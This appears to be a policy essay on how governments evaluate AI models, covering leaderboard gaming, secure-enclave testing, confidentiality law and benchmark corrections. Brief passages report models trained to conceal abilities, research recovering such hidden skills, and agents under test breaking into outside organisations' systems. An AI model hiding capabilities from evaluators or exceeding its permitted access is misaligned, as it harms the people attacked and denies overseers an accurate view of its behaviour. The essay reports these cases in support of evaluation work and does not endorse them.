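On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected samples of these contests and found that the 27 private variants Cruz and Aji mention came from Meta. Meta tested them in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten of its own between January and March. Developers could see each variant's score and were free to withhold any they disliked.

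To find out how much luck a developer could exploit, Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this conflict of interest.

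LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them, and it pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. They did overlap, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that picks its best result is taking advantage of that margin of error. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It estimates that the gain is about 11 rating points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it eventually falls to zero.

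Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, but under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of a model tested this way now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. A fixed government test gets no new votes, so any luck in the first score would remain. It needs a limit on entries, as NIST has for face recognition, or a rule that every score becomes public. Singh and colleagues recommend both, with at most three variants under test at once.

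Private variants give developers questions as well as scores. When Singh's team went from one variant to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. This may be tolerable for a site that gets new questions every day, but on a fixed hidden test it would give the developer the test questions.

### A sealed machine for the questions and the model

The Ladder and the reusable holdout protect the answer key, but they do not protect questions that the evaluator sends to a developer's servers. The double-blind pilot that Google DeepMind and its partners described in November 2026 was meant to avoid this exposure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the pilot placed the evaluators' questions and the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite together inside a secure enclave.

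An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages that outsiders can check against the manufacturer's certificates. It also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave ends. The data centre's operator can switch the machine off but shouldn't be able to read what the enclave holds.

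Before either side uploads anything, the chip produces a signed hash of the software it has loaded, and each side compares it with the hash it expects. This check, called attestation, protects the evaluator because encryption alone would not stop the program inside from copying the questions and sending them out. If the hashes match, the developer sends its weights and the program that runs them, and the evaluator sends its questions, all over encrypted connections.

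Both sides then have to approve the code, even though it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. These could include harmless operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, but not opening a network connection. Once both sides agree, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients they chose, and shuts down.

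The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. One set of questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. In a 2024 trial, the British institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of data. As far as the participants know, the new pilot was the first to protect one organisation's private model and another's private benchmark at the same time.

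### What the evaluators still had to trust

The evaluators had to trust the chip makers, because anyone with the signing secrets could fake an enclave. They also had to trust Google, which was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, even though they were trying to hide their questions from it. The scheme assumes that the chip maker and the cloud provider won't work together against the user. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report.

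The check on hidden code was also incomplete. Gemini depends on Google's private software, and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to approved operations. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its hash, although its source code is public. Trask and colleagues disclose all of these gaps, but their phrase for the method, "cryptographic guarantees", overstates what the pilot achieved. If the uninspected code had copied the questions somewhere it shouldn't, the evaluators might not have found out.

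Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted the signing keys of enclaves built on Intel and AMD chips. This casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by inspecting the memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an ordinary hacker can't easily get but the company that owns the building has. Nobody has suggested that Google did this. A government evaluator could reduce the risk by running the enclave in its own data centre or with a cloud company that has no stake in the model.

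### What one small model leaves unshown

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the smallest model in a family that Google released in 2025, and it fits on one processor. The largest models need many machines with protected connections between them, which the team lists as its next step. The team says that computing costs are no longer the main obstacle and that legal agreements and code reviews take most of the effort. Those tasks would be a problem for an evaluator with two weeks to test a new model.

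The pilot also used questions and answers, whereas many of the tests that matter to governments give an agent tools and let it work for hours. An agent that has to install software or attack a practice network needs connections that an enclave is supposed to block. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop at once if a model tampered with its surroundings, because the hash would no longer match. But they also say the chip measures each layer of software as it loads, so a later change in memory would not necessarily alter the hash.

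The team published no scores from the pilot and no comparison with Google's ordinary service. Running some public questions in both the enclave and the ordinary service would have shown whether the model behaved the same in each. An evaluator also needs to know that customers get the model it tested. It can record a hash of the weights in the enclave, but it can't check that hash against the weights on the developer's public service.

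An enclave wouldn't stop a developer from entering 27 variants either. If the developer sees an exact score for each one, it can learn about the answer key from those scores, so the evaluator would still have to limit entries and feedback.

### Contracts and downloaded weights

More simply, evaluators can already test a model on the developer's servers under a contract that forbids the developer from logging the questions, or download the weights of an open model and run it themselves.

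| Arrangement | Who could see the questions | What the evaluator has to trust | Models it works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-logging contract | The developer and its cloud provider | The developer's honesty and care | Any model the developer offers, including with tools |
| Secure enclave | Nobody else, if everything works | The chip makers, the attestation service and any code it can't inspect | One small model so far |
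| Downloaded weights | Nobody else | Its own security | Models with public weights |

Running a model from downloaded weights protects the questions best, but this isn't possible for most leading American models because their weights are private. Trask and colleagues know of no leading developer that has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of its private weights to keep a benchmark secret.

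A no-logging contract works with the largest models and needs no special hardware, so it will probably remain the normal method for some time. But the evaluator can't see a breach, as with developers' ordinary promises not to train on customers' data. An engineer might switch on logging to fix a fault and forget to switch it off, and the questions could then end up in a training set. The law can penalize a breach, but that is of little use if nobody discovers it.

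An evaluator could look for a leak with the same kind of random split that reveals training on published questions. It would send one half of its questions to developers under contract and use the other half only inside enclaves. This would work only for models small enough to run in an enclave, but a developer's small models are often trained on much the same data as its large ones, so a leak might show up in the small models too.

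## Should what a company shows an evaluator be usable against it?

Contracts and enclaves can stop a developer and an evaluator from copying each other's secrets, but they don't determine what a government may do with what it learns. Statistical agencies have a strict rule that no tax office, police force or regulator may use a respondent's answers against that respondent.

### Why a regulator wanted the census forms

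American statisticians developed the rule in the late nineteenth century to get full and accurate answers from businesses, as Anderson and Seltzer (2009) recount in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*. Firms feared that regulators, tax collectors or competitors would see their answers. A 1909 statute limited manufacturers' census answers to statistical uses, and President Taft publicly promised that the 1910 census had nothing to do with taxation or law enforcement.

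In the late 1950s the Federal Trade Commission asked the Census Bureau for the forms of companies it was investigating. Ed Goldfield, a senior official at the bureau, refused and suggested that the commission use its own legal powers to demand the same information. As he recalled in 1991, the commission's staff objected that companies had answered the census honestly because they expected no harm from it, and would be less honest with a regulator. If the commission had often been given census forms, companies would presumably have stopped answering the census honestly.

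The commission then demanded the copies that companies had kept. The Supreme Court allowed this by six votes to three in a 1961 case against the St. Regis Paper Company. Congress reversed the result a year later by making the copies immune from legal process. The commission could still ask for the underlying facts in its own name, because the law protects only a company's report to the statisticians and doesn't cover the conduct described in it.

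The sixth of the UN's principles, as published by the UK Statistics Authority (2015), requires agencies to keep data on individual people and companies "strictly confidential" and use it only for statistics. US protection for such data outside the Census Bureau was patchy until 2002. In 1991, for instance, the Justice Department ruled that the government's energy statistics agency had to hand over individual oil companies' data on request.

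The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) extended the promise to all federal statistical agencies. Under the current version, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, an agency that has promised confidentiality may release identifiable data for a non-statistical purpose only if the respondent gives informed consent and the agency's head approves. An employee or contractor who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. A statistical agency that might use answers for a non-statistical purpose must warn the public before collecting them.

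### Names for the Secret Service

A later law can cancel such a promise. In March 1942, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the commerce secretary give any record in the department, including census returns, to any agency that wanted it for the war. A census director who resisted such sharing had already retired under pressure from the Roosevelt administration, and his successor, J.C. Capt, proposed the change.

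Population counts from the Census Bureau helped the military find and intern Japanese Americans on the West Coast. The counts named nobody, but Kenneth Prewitt, a later director of the bureau, told LAist that they showed which blocks to go to. The bureau also gave out names. In August 1943 the treasury secretary asked for a list of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, because the Secret Service was investigating a threat against the president. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the bureau complied within seven days, and HeraldNet reports that the list covered 79 people. The man who had made the threat was already in a mental hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

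For decades the bureau denied releasing any names. In *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to a federal commission on the internment, Okamura complained that since the 1960 census the bureau had even boasted in its publicity of refusing to give names to the War Department. Anderson and Seltzer eventually found the 1943 correspondence in the Commerce Department's files.

The release was legal at the time, so criminal penalties couldn't have prevented it. The act also covered records the department already held, so it undid a promise people had relied on when they answered in 1940. Congress restored the protection in 1947. A company deciding what to show an AI evaluator has the same reason to consider both current law and how future governments might change it.

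### How much do promises change answers?

Promises of confidentiality affect response less than the statisticians' arguments suggest, at least among households. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 review by Eleanor Singer and two colleagues, pooled experiments in which researchers gave people stronger or weaker promises of confidentiality. Stronger promises did not improve response in general, but they improved it slightly when the questions were sensitive.

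In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues described imaginary surveys to people online and ran a real survey by post. Under normal conditions, telling people how likely they were to be identified made little difference to their willingness to take part. Describing the harm that might follow made them less willing.

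An AI developer's position is closer to the second case, because the questions are sensitive and its lawyers can easily work out the harm. But these experiments studied ordinary people, and the evidence on companies is mostly testimony from officials with an interest in the answer. In 1961, while the St. Regis case was pending, census director Richard Scammon wrote that the dispute had made businesses suspicious and that some of the largest were missing from a few of the bureau's basic series. His account is consistent with the theory, but he was asking the Justice Department to stop demanding the forms, so he had reason to stress the damage.

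### Four companies and one total

Statistical agencies can keep their promise and still publish because they report on groups, but a total can still reveal information about a single company if the group is small. Suppose four AI developers confidentially tell an agency how many serious security incidents each had in a year, and the answers are 60, 35, 3 and 2. The agency wants to publish only the total, 100.

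The company with 35 incidents can subtract its own number and learn that the largest figure is at most 65. The true figure is 60, so this estimate is only 5 too high, or about 8 percent. Agencies guard against this with the p% rule, which sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data* explains in a handbook for statisticians. If *X* is the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when

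*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

The left side is the smaller companies' combined contribution, which is also the error in the second company's estimate. With *p* at 15, the smaller companies would need at least 9 incidents between them to hide the largest company's count. They have 5, so the agency can't publish the total. It would also have to withhold any other figure that would let readers work out the total.

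A total for four companies with 25 incidents each would easily pass, so the rule allows some totals even for a small industry. But few companies build the most capable models, and one or two of them may account for most of whatever the agency is counting, so many industry totals would fail. Differential privacy wouldn't solve this, because noise large enough to hide one company among four would make the total nearly useless.

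Even a safe total would not tell people whether a particular model is dangerous, which is what they ask an AI evaluator. CIPSEA defines a statistical purpose as describing groups without identifying their members. A report on GLM-5.2 identifies the model and its developer in the title, so the evaluator can't simply adopt the statistical agencies' promise to use data only for statistical purposes.

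### Candour or action

People who want to separate evaluation from enforcement argue that a company will show more to someone who can't punish it. It may offer a model months before launch, let its engineers speak freely, or point out a weakness that testers would have missed. Scammon similarly argued that the census needed companies to answer promptly, before their lawyers had considered what each figure might mean under other laws. A developer that fears a fine also has more reason to train its model to hide what it can do.

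Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee when Congress debated the St. Regis decision, argued forcefully for the opposing view. He wanted antitrust officials to see the original census returns, and said that justice should not become "blind man's buff, played by different departments of the same government". Congress rejected his argument for the census, but it is stronger for AI. Antitrust officials have time to investigate a paper company's market share separately. But if testers find, a few days before a model's planned release, that it can help an amateur make a pathogen, someone has to be able to act on that finding before the release.

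Which side is right depends on two quantities that nobody has measured: how much companies hide when they fear enforcement, and how often they fix a problem when nobody can make them. Suppose ten models have a dangerous ability. Without enforcement, evaluators learn of nine and the developers fix five. With enforcement, evaluators learn of only six, but the government makes the developers fix all six. Enforcement is then slightly better. If evaluators learned of only four because companies were afraid, enforcement would be worse.

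### Brussels

The EU has chosen enforcement. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and also shapes the codes and guidelines that interpret them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) says a bad test result could lead to a demand for more information, a request for safety measures, removal of the model from the market or, in extreme cases, a fine. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

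Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials must protect a company's business secrets from outsiders, but they may use whatever they need to prove an infringement. The rules contain nothing like the promise statistical agencies make. Officials can test a model before opening a formal case, and in an emergency they can keep it off the market on preliminary evidence.

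The same rules make the Office less dependent on a company's candour. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and all the access the company's employees have. It can also order the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Evaluators elsewhere have to negotiate this by contract. With the weights, testers can look for hidden abilities by training the model a little further. In 2024 experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, this often brought back skills that a model had been trained to conceal. But testers still have to know what to look for, and the developer's employees are best placed to tell them.

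The first cases are under way. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies disclosed the incidents and voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, Bloomberg reported, although a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

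Supporters of separation could argue that these cases will teach other developers to disclose less. That is plausible, but the cases are a weak test of it. The organisations the agents attacked might have gone public anyway, and the Commission has not fined anyone. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act, which exempts research, covers the tests. And the cases began with incidents the companies reported, not with an evaluation the Office ran. Supporters of enforcement can point out that the voluntary documents were not enough.

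### Washington and London

Unlike Brussels, neither CAISI nor the British institute can fine anyone, but no statute like CIPSEA separates their evaluations from enforcement by stopping them from passing findings to departments that can act. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. CAISI's results reportedly had little influence when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026, but Anthropic had no legal guarantee of this when it gave CAISI access.

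The classified benchmark that Trump ordered in June 2026 blurs the line further. The National Security Agency will use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and it may or may not tell developers their results, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." So far the label leads only to a request for early access, which a developer can refuse. But a company can't contest a result it never sees, and a later order could attach heavier consequences to the same test.

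The closest American precedent for these voluntary arrangements is the Bureau of Mines, which in the 1950s collected oil statistics from companies that were free to refuse. The bureau promised on its forms to keep each company's data from everyone except defence agencies. The Justice Department, which was investigating oil prices, gained access anyway in 1957. The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, warned that the figures would be worthless if one large firm stopped reporting, because a few companies accounted for most production. An AI evaluator that works with five developers is also vulnerable to one of them withdrawing.

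Nobody learned whether Ankeny was right, because officials kept the matter quiet. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better," one wrote in an internal memo that Anderson and Seltzer found. Secrecy may have kept companies cooperating for a while, but only because they still trusted a promise the government had already broken.

The British institute provides some support for separation. Developers give it models, and it can't penalize them for what it finds, but they also get free expert testing, so the lack of penalties may not be why they cooperate. If the institute found a grave danger in a model whose developer wanted to launch anyway, it could warn ministers and the public but couldn't stop the release. Paskov and colleagues note that in 2024 sixteen companies pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The developer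 decides what is appropriate.

### A narrower promise

A government could promise less than a statistical agency does and still give companies a reason to be open. It would keep weights, logs and trade secrets confidential, but publish the scores. If a score crossed a threshold announced beforehand, the government would take protective action, such as delaying a release or requiring stronger safeguards. It would also promise not to use volunteered material as evidence for a fine.

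American aviation works somewhat like this. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which is not their regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use those reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes, but it can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere. Similarly, under the European Commission's competition policy, the first company to reveal a secret cartel can avoid a fine. The Commission could offer a developer a smaller fine, or none, for promptly reporting that its agent had escaped a test. The fine for hiding such an incident should then be larger than the fine for the incident itself, or companies would gain little by coming forward.

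A threshold gives developers a reason to make their models score just below it. A dangerous model can also score below it by chance. Suppose the government acts when a model can answer half of the questions on a 200-question test on dangerous biology. A model whose true ability is exactly at that threshold will score below it about half the time. The standard error at that level is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the government could begin to act two standard errors lower, at 43 percent. That would catch some harmless models, so the first step should be a longer test rather than a ban.

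Even if a company is promised that what it shows an evaluator won't be used against it, publishing the results would still give it some reason to hide information. A census respondent faces neither punishment nor publicity, but a developer whose model is publicly rated dangerous may lose customers even if no regulator acts. The evaluator can at least get each company's consent to publication before anyone knows the score, as NIST does for face recognition.

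The evaluator should also keep less. When a congressional committee threatened in the 1920s to subpoena car makers' answers, the commissioner of labor statistics, Ethelbert Stewart, reportedly replied, "You do, and I'll burn them first." An evaluator can agree in advance to return the weights and delete the company's documents on a fixed date, keeping only what it needs to check the published score. A future government could still change the law, as Congress did in 1942, but it could not seize material from the evaluator that had already been returned or deleted.

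## How should a benchmark be corrected after its results are out?

An evaluator that deletes too much can't correct its mistakes. If it finds a wrong answer in its key a year after publishing a score, it needs the model's original answers to work out what the score should have been. Statistical agencies expect to change their figures and plan for it, so economists rarely treat a revision as a scandal.

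Statistical agencies often revise published figures because some of the data arrive late. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its monthly count of jobs before many of the employers in its survey have replied, and revises the count in each of the next two months as more replies arrive. If the bureau waited for every reply, its first figure would be more accurate but too old to be much use. An agency may also revise its figures because it has adopted a better method, such as a new way of removing seasonal patterns like Christmas hiring. Sometimes the reason is a mistake by a member of staff, which is the only one of these three reasons that is a failure.

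### The 911,000 missing jobs

In its annual benchmark revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its March job count to match the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all American employers file. On 9 September 2025, its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that there were 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the bureau had reported, a difference of 0.6 percent. In February 2026, its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) gave the final difference as 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent.

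A revision of half a percent to total employment matters because most people care about job growth, which is a small difference between two very large numbers. The National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Job Gains Revised Down by Nearly 1 Million* notes that the economy had appeared to add 1.76 million jobs in the year to March 2025, and that the preliminary revision left only 847,000. Reuters reported that the final revision also cut growth for the calendar year 2025 from 584,000 jobs to 181,000. AI scores have the same weakness when readers care about the gap between two models. If one model scores 80 and another 82, an error of one point in each could double the gap or close it.

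The tax records show how large the error was by March but not when it arose. The bureau therefore adjusts the 11 months before March and the nine months after it to fit the new level, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). It spreads the error evenly over the year leading up to March, so a downward revision of 862,000 jobs lowers each month's growth by about 72,000.

The bureau largely handled this revision as a good policy would require. In September it announced that the final figure would come out in February with the January jobs report, and it left the official series unchanged until then so that people would not be working from two sets of numbers. It also said the error probably arose because businesses had reported fewer jobs in their tax records than in the survey, and because those that ignored the survey had fewer jobs than those that answered. It warned that both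 counts contain errors, so a revised figure is better than the first one but still not exact.

A policy should also require an agency to keep its old figures, which economists call vintages, so that anyone can see what a minister or an investor knew at the time. The agency should deal with mistakes faster than with late data. If it finds a typing error in March, it should disclose the error promptly rather than wait until the following February.

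Finally, the agency should keep a record of past revisions so people can tell whether a new one is unusual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' announcement gives an average absolute revision of 0.2 percent over the previous ten years and a maximum of 0.3 percent. But a year earlier the bureau had put the revision for March 2024 at 0.4 percent. A suspicious reader would check this number, and although there may be a technical reason for the difference, the announcement doesn't give one.

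### When a revision looks like bias

Many readers were suspicious by then, because President Trump had accused the bureau of rigging its figures against him when he dismissed its commissioner. Some of the evidence seems to fit his story. As the Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says* points out, the revised period included only the first two months of his second term. Most of the jobs removed from the count had therefore made President Biden's record look better. The previous year's revision was also downward.

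But the bureau published its preliminary estimate of that earlier revision, a cut of 818,000 jobs, on 21 August 2024, eleven weeks before the election, which an agency trying to help Kamala Harris would hardly have done. Outsiders can also check the bureau's work, because the counts from the tax records are public. Economists used them to predict a final revision of between 750,000 and 900,000 jobs for March 2025, Reuters reported, and the actual figure fell inside that range.

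The job count has a strong tendency to fall when the bureau checks it against state data, according to Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*. But the bureau raised its count for March 2022 by about half a million. A run of revisions in one direction still suggests a fault in the method, such as a poor allowance for firms that don't reply, and the agency should look for it. The latest preliminary revision is much smaller, a cut of 79,000 jobs or 0.1 percent for March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). The final revision is due in February 2027.

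### News and noise

Two simple averages help to separate a lean in one direction from ordinary inaccuracy. Let *P* be the preliminary value, *L* the later one and *R* = *L* − *P* the revision. For *n* revisions,

mean revision = Σ*R*/*n*, and mean absolute revision = Σ|*R*|/*n*.

If large upward and downward revisions cancel out, the mean revision is near zero but the mean absolute revision is large. If all the revisions go the same way, the two are equal in size.

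In a 1986 paper on American national income, the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro asked whether anyone could have predicted the revisions. A revision is news if the agency had already made the best use of what it knew, and the change comes only from information that arrived later. Nobody can then predict *R* from *P*. A revision is noise if the preliminary value was the later one plus a random error. In that case *R* is unrelated to *L* but can be partly predicted from *P*, because an unusually high first figure probably contains a positive error and will tend to be revised down. To tell the cases apart, one fits a straight line predicting *R* from *P* and another predicting *R* from *L*, and checks whether each slope differs from zero. Mankiw and Shapiro found that the national income revisions were mostly news.

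This example applies the test to invented scores from an AI evaluator that publishes a preliminary score for each of six models two weeks after launch and a fuller one six weeks later.

| Model | Preliminary score (*P*) | Later score (*L*) | Revision (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 60 | +3 |
| B | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| C | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| D | 65 | 66 | +1 |
| E | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| F | 66 | 70 | +4 |

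The mean revision is 6/6, or +1 point, and the mean absolute revision is 10/6, or 1.7 points. To get the slope of *R* on *P*, we subtract each column's average from its values, multiply the two differences for each model and add the products, which gives −24. Dividing by the sum of the squared differences for *P*, which is 94, gives a slope of −0.26. The same calculation with *L* in place of *P* gives 0/70, or zero. A negative slope on *P* with a zero slope on *L* is the pattern for noise.

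The distinction matters because an evaluator can do something about noise but can only wait for news. To deal with noise, it could give each model more attempts at each question before the first report, or tell readers that a preliminary score typically moves about a quarter of the way back towards the average. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion. The standard error of the first slope is about 0.22 and that of the mean revision about 0.9 points, so chance could easily have produced both. An evaluator would need to keep its record for years before the test became informative.

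### Corrections that raise every score

AI benchmarks can contain far more errors than a jobs figure. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350, and links to the old version. When Epoch recomputed the scores of selected models, the scores rose and the ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcement.

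Old scores stay in circulation after their publisher replaces them. OpenAI's 2024 claim that o3 scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath and Epoch's later figure of about 10 percent were both based on uncorrected problems. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still showed results from the 300-problem version in April 2026. Anyone who saved that chart has numbers that can't be compared with Epoch's current ones, so every score needs to appear with its benchmark version.

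Different people have made several corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, and released a smaller, vetted set (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the test creators' own checks, which put the rate at which experts disagree with the answers at 15.4 percent overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The creators also plan a version that they will keep updating.

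In the most thorough revision, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only an answer's explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so these counts don't mean that three-quarters of the test was wrong. They reran the models on the corrected set, and the seven in their results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points. Because every model gained, the mean revision and the mean absolute revision are both 9.0 points. The order stayed the same, apart from a broken tie, but some gaps narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

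Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on this test, so they need to record their decisions in enough detail for a rival to check them. They do this by noting which part of each revised question changed and what kind of error it contained. But their paper has slips of its own, such as giving DeepSeek's gain as 11.5 points in the table and 10.79 in the text.

Wrong answer keys mostly hurt good models, so a correction should usually raise scores. But the way people look for errors may exaggerate the increase. People tend to check a question when strong models keep disagreeing with the answer key. If the key is wrong and the models agree with it, perhaps because they have memorised it, nobody has a reason to check. In Zhai and colleagues' project, experts examined every question, but the team also had several AI models try each one eight times and treated strong disagreement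 as a warning sign. An evaluator can guard against this bias by also checking a random sample of questions, including some that every model gets right.

### Withdrawing a test

OpenAI took a different course with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that it had helped clean up in 2024. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Many of the grading programs required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The benchmark was also contaminated, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

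OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test in February 2026, without fixing its tasks or recomputing any scores, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

The second audit's results suggest that some flaws raise scores. Automated checks with a final human review found 27.4 percent of the public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers found 34.1 percent broken, yet the best model had passed 80.3 percent. Even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks making up at least about 8 percent of the test by the first estimate, or 14 percent by the second. Some of those tasks have marking programs that accept incomplete repairs. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered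 a detail that the instructions left out.

Retiring a test this damaged is reasonable, and OpenAI published examples that anyone can inspect. But OpenAI is also one of the companies the test ranks, and it announced the decision after progress on the test had slowed. A statistical agency that abandoned an index just as the index became unflattering would face questions about its motives. A public evaluator could avoid such questions by setting its retirement rule in advance. For example, it could commit to replacing any test in which more than 10 percent of a random sample of items are faulty.

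A public evaluation body would also need to tell readers about problems it already knows of. Five months after OpenAI's announcement, CAISI included SWE-bench Verified in its report on GLM-5.2 and described the test without mentioning the flawed tasks or the contamination. It used 489 of the 500 tasks and did not explain why it left out the other 11.

### METR's new estimates for old models

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, changed its test and its software at the same time. The test measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, for a total of 228, up from 170. Some of the old tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly marked. METR recomputed the horizons of 14 of 33 models. Several of the rest were no longer available or had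 never been near the frontier.

METR's table gives the original and revised estimates for seven models. The estimated time horizon fell 57 percent for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55 percent for GPT-5. The mean revision for the seven is +4 percent, but the mean absolute revision is 30 percent, so a reader who saw only the first average would think the estimates had barely changed.

These revisions lowered the estimates for models with short time horizons and raised them for models with long ones, so they don't look like news or noise. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the revision on the old estimate is about +0.26, whereas news would give zero and noise a negative number. This suggests that the new tasks measure something slightly different, as METR also believes. The evidence is weak, because nearly all of the slope comes from two versions of GPT-4. Still, the revisions shortened the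 estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

METR then found a plain mistake in how it calculated time horizons. It fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and a penalty in the calculation made the curve too flat. Correcting this in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. METR explained the error in detail on 20 March and pointed out that a larger uncertainty remains, because a different choice of tasks could often halve or double an estimate.

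METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated list of updates and still shows the original series beside the new one. The entry for 3 March records the correction but not its size, which readers had to find elsewhere. This is still better than CAISI's practice. At the foot of its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the dates "Released May 1, 2026, Updated May 2, 2026" but does not say what changed. One more sentence would have told readers whether the update changed a score or only corrected punctuation.

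### Linking an old test to a new one

Price statisticians replace part of what they measure all the time, because people stop buying some things and start buying others. They connect the two baskets by pricing both in the same month. Suppose a price index stands at 120 in December, when the agency changes its basket, and the new basket costs £500 in December and £510 in January. The January index is

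120 × 510/500 = 122.4.

The two baskets can cost quite different amounts. Statisticians use the old basket to calculate the index through December, and only the change in the new basket's cost to calculate it after that.

An AI evaluator can do something similar by running the same models on an old test and a new one. Adding a fixed number of percentage points to a score could push it above 100, so test designers often convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a model gets 60 percent on the old test and 45 percent on the new one. Its log-odds are 0.41 and −0.20, so the new test is harder by 0.61. A later model gets 70 percent on the new test, which is 0.85 in log-odds. Adding 0.61 gives about 1.45, which converts back to about 81 percent on the old test. In practice, an evaluator would estimate the difference in difficulty from several models, because an error in a single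 model's scores would carry over to every later comparison.

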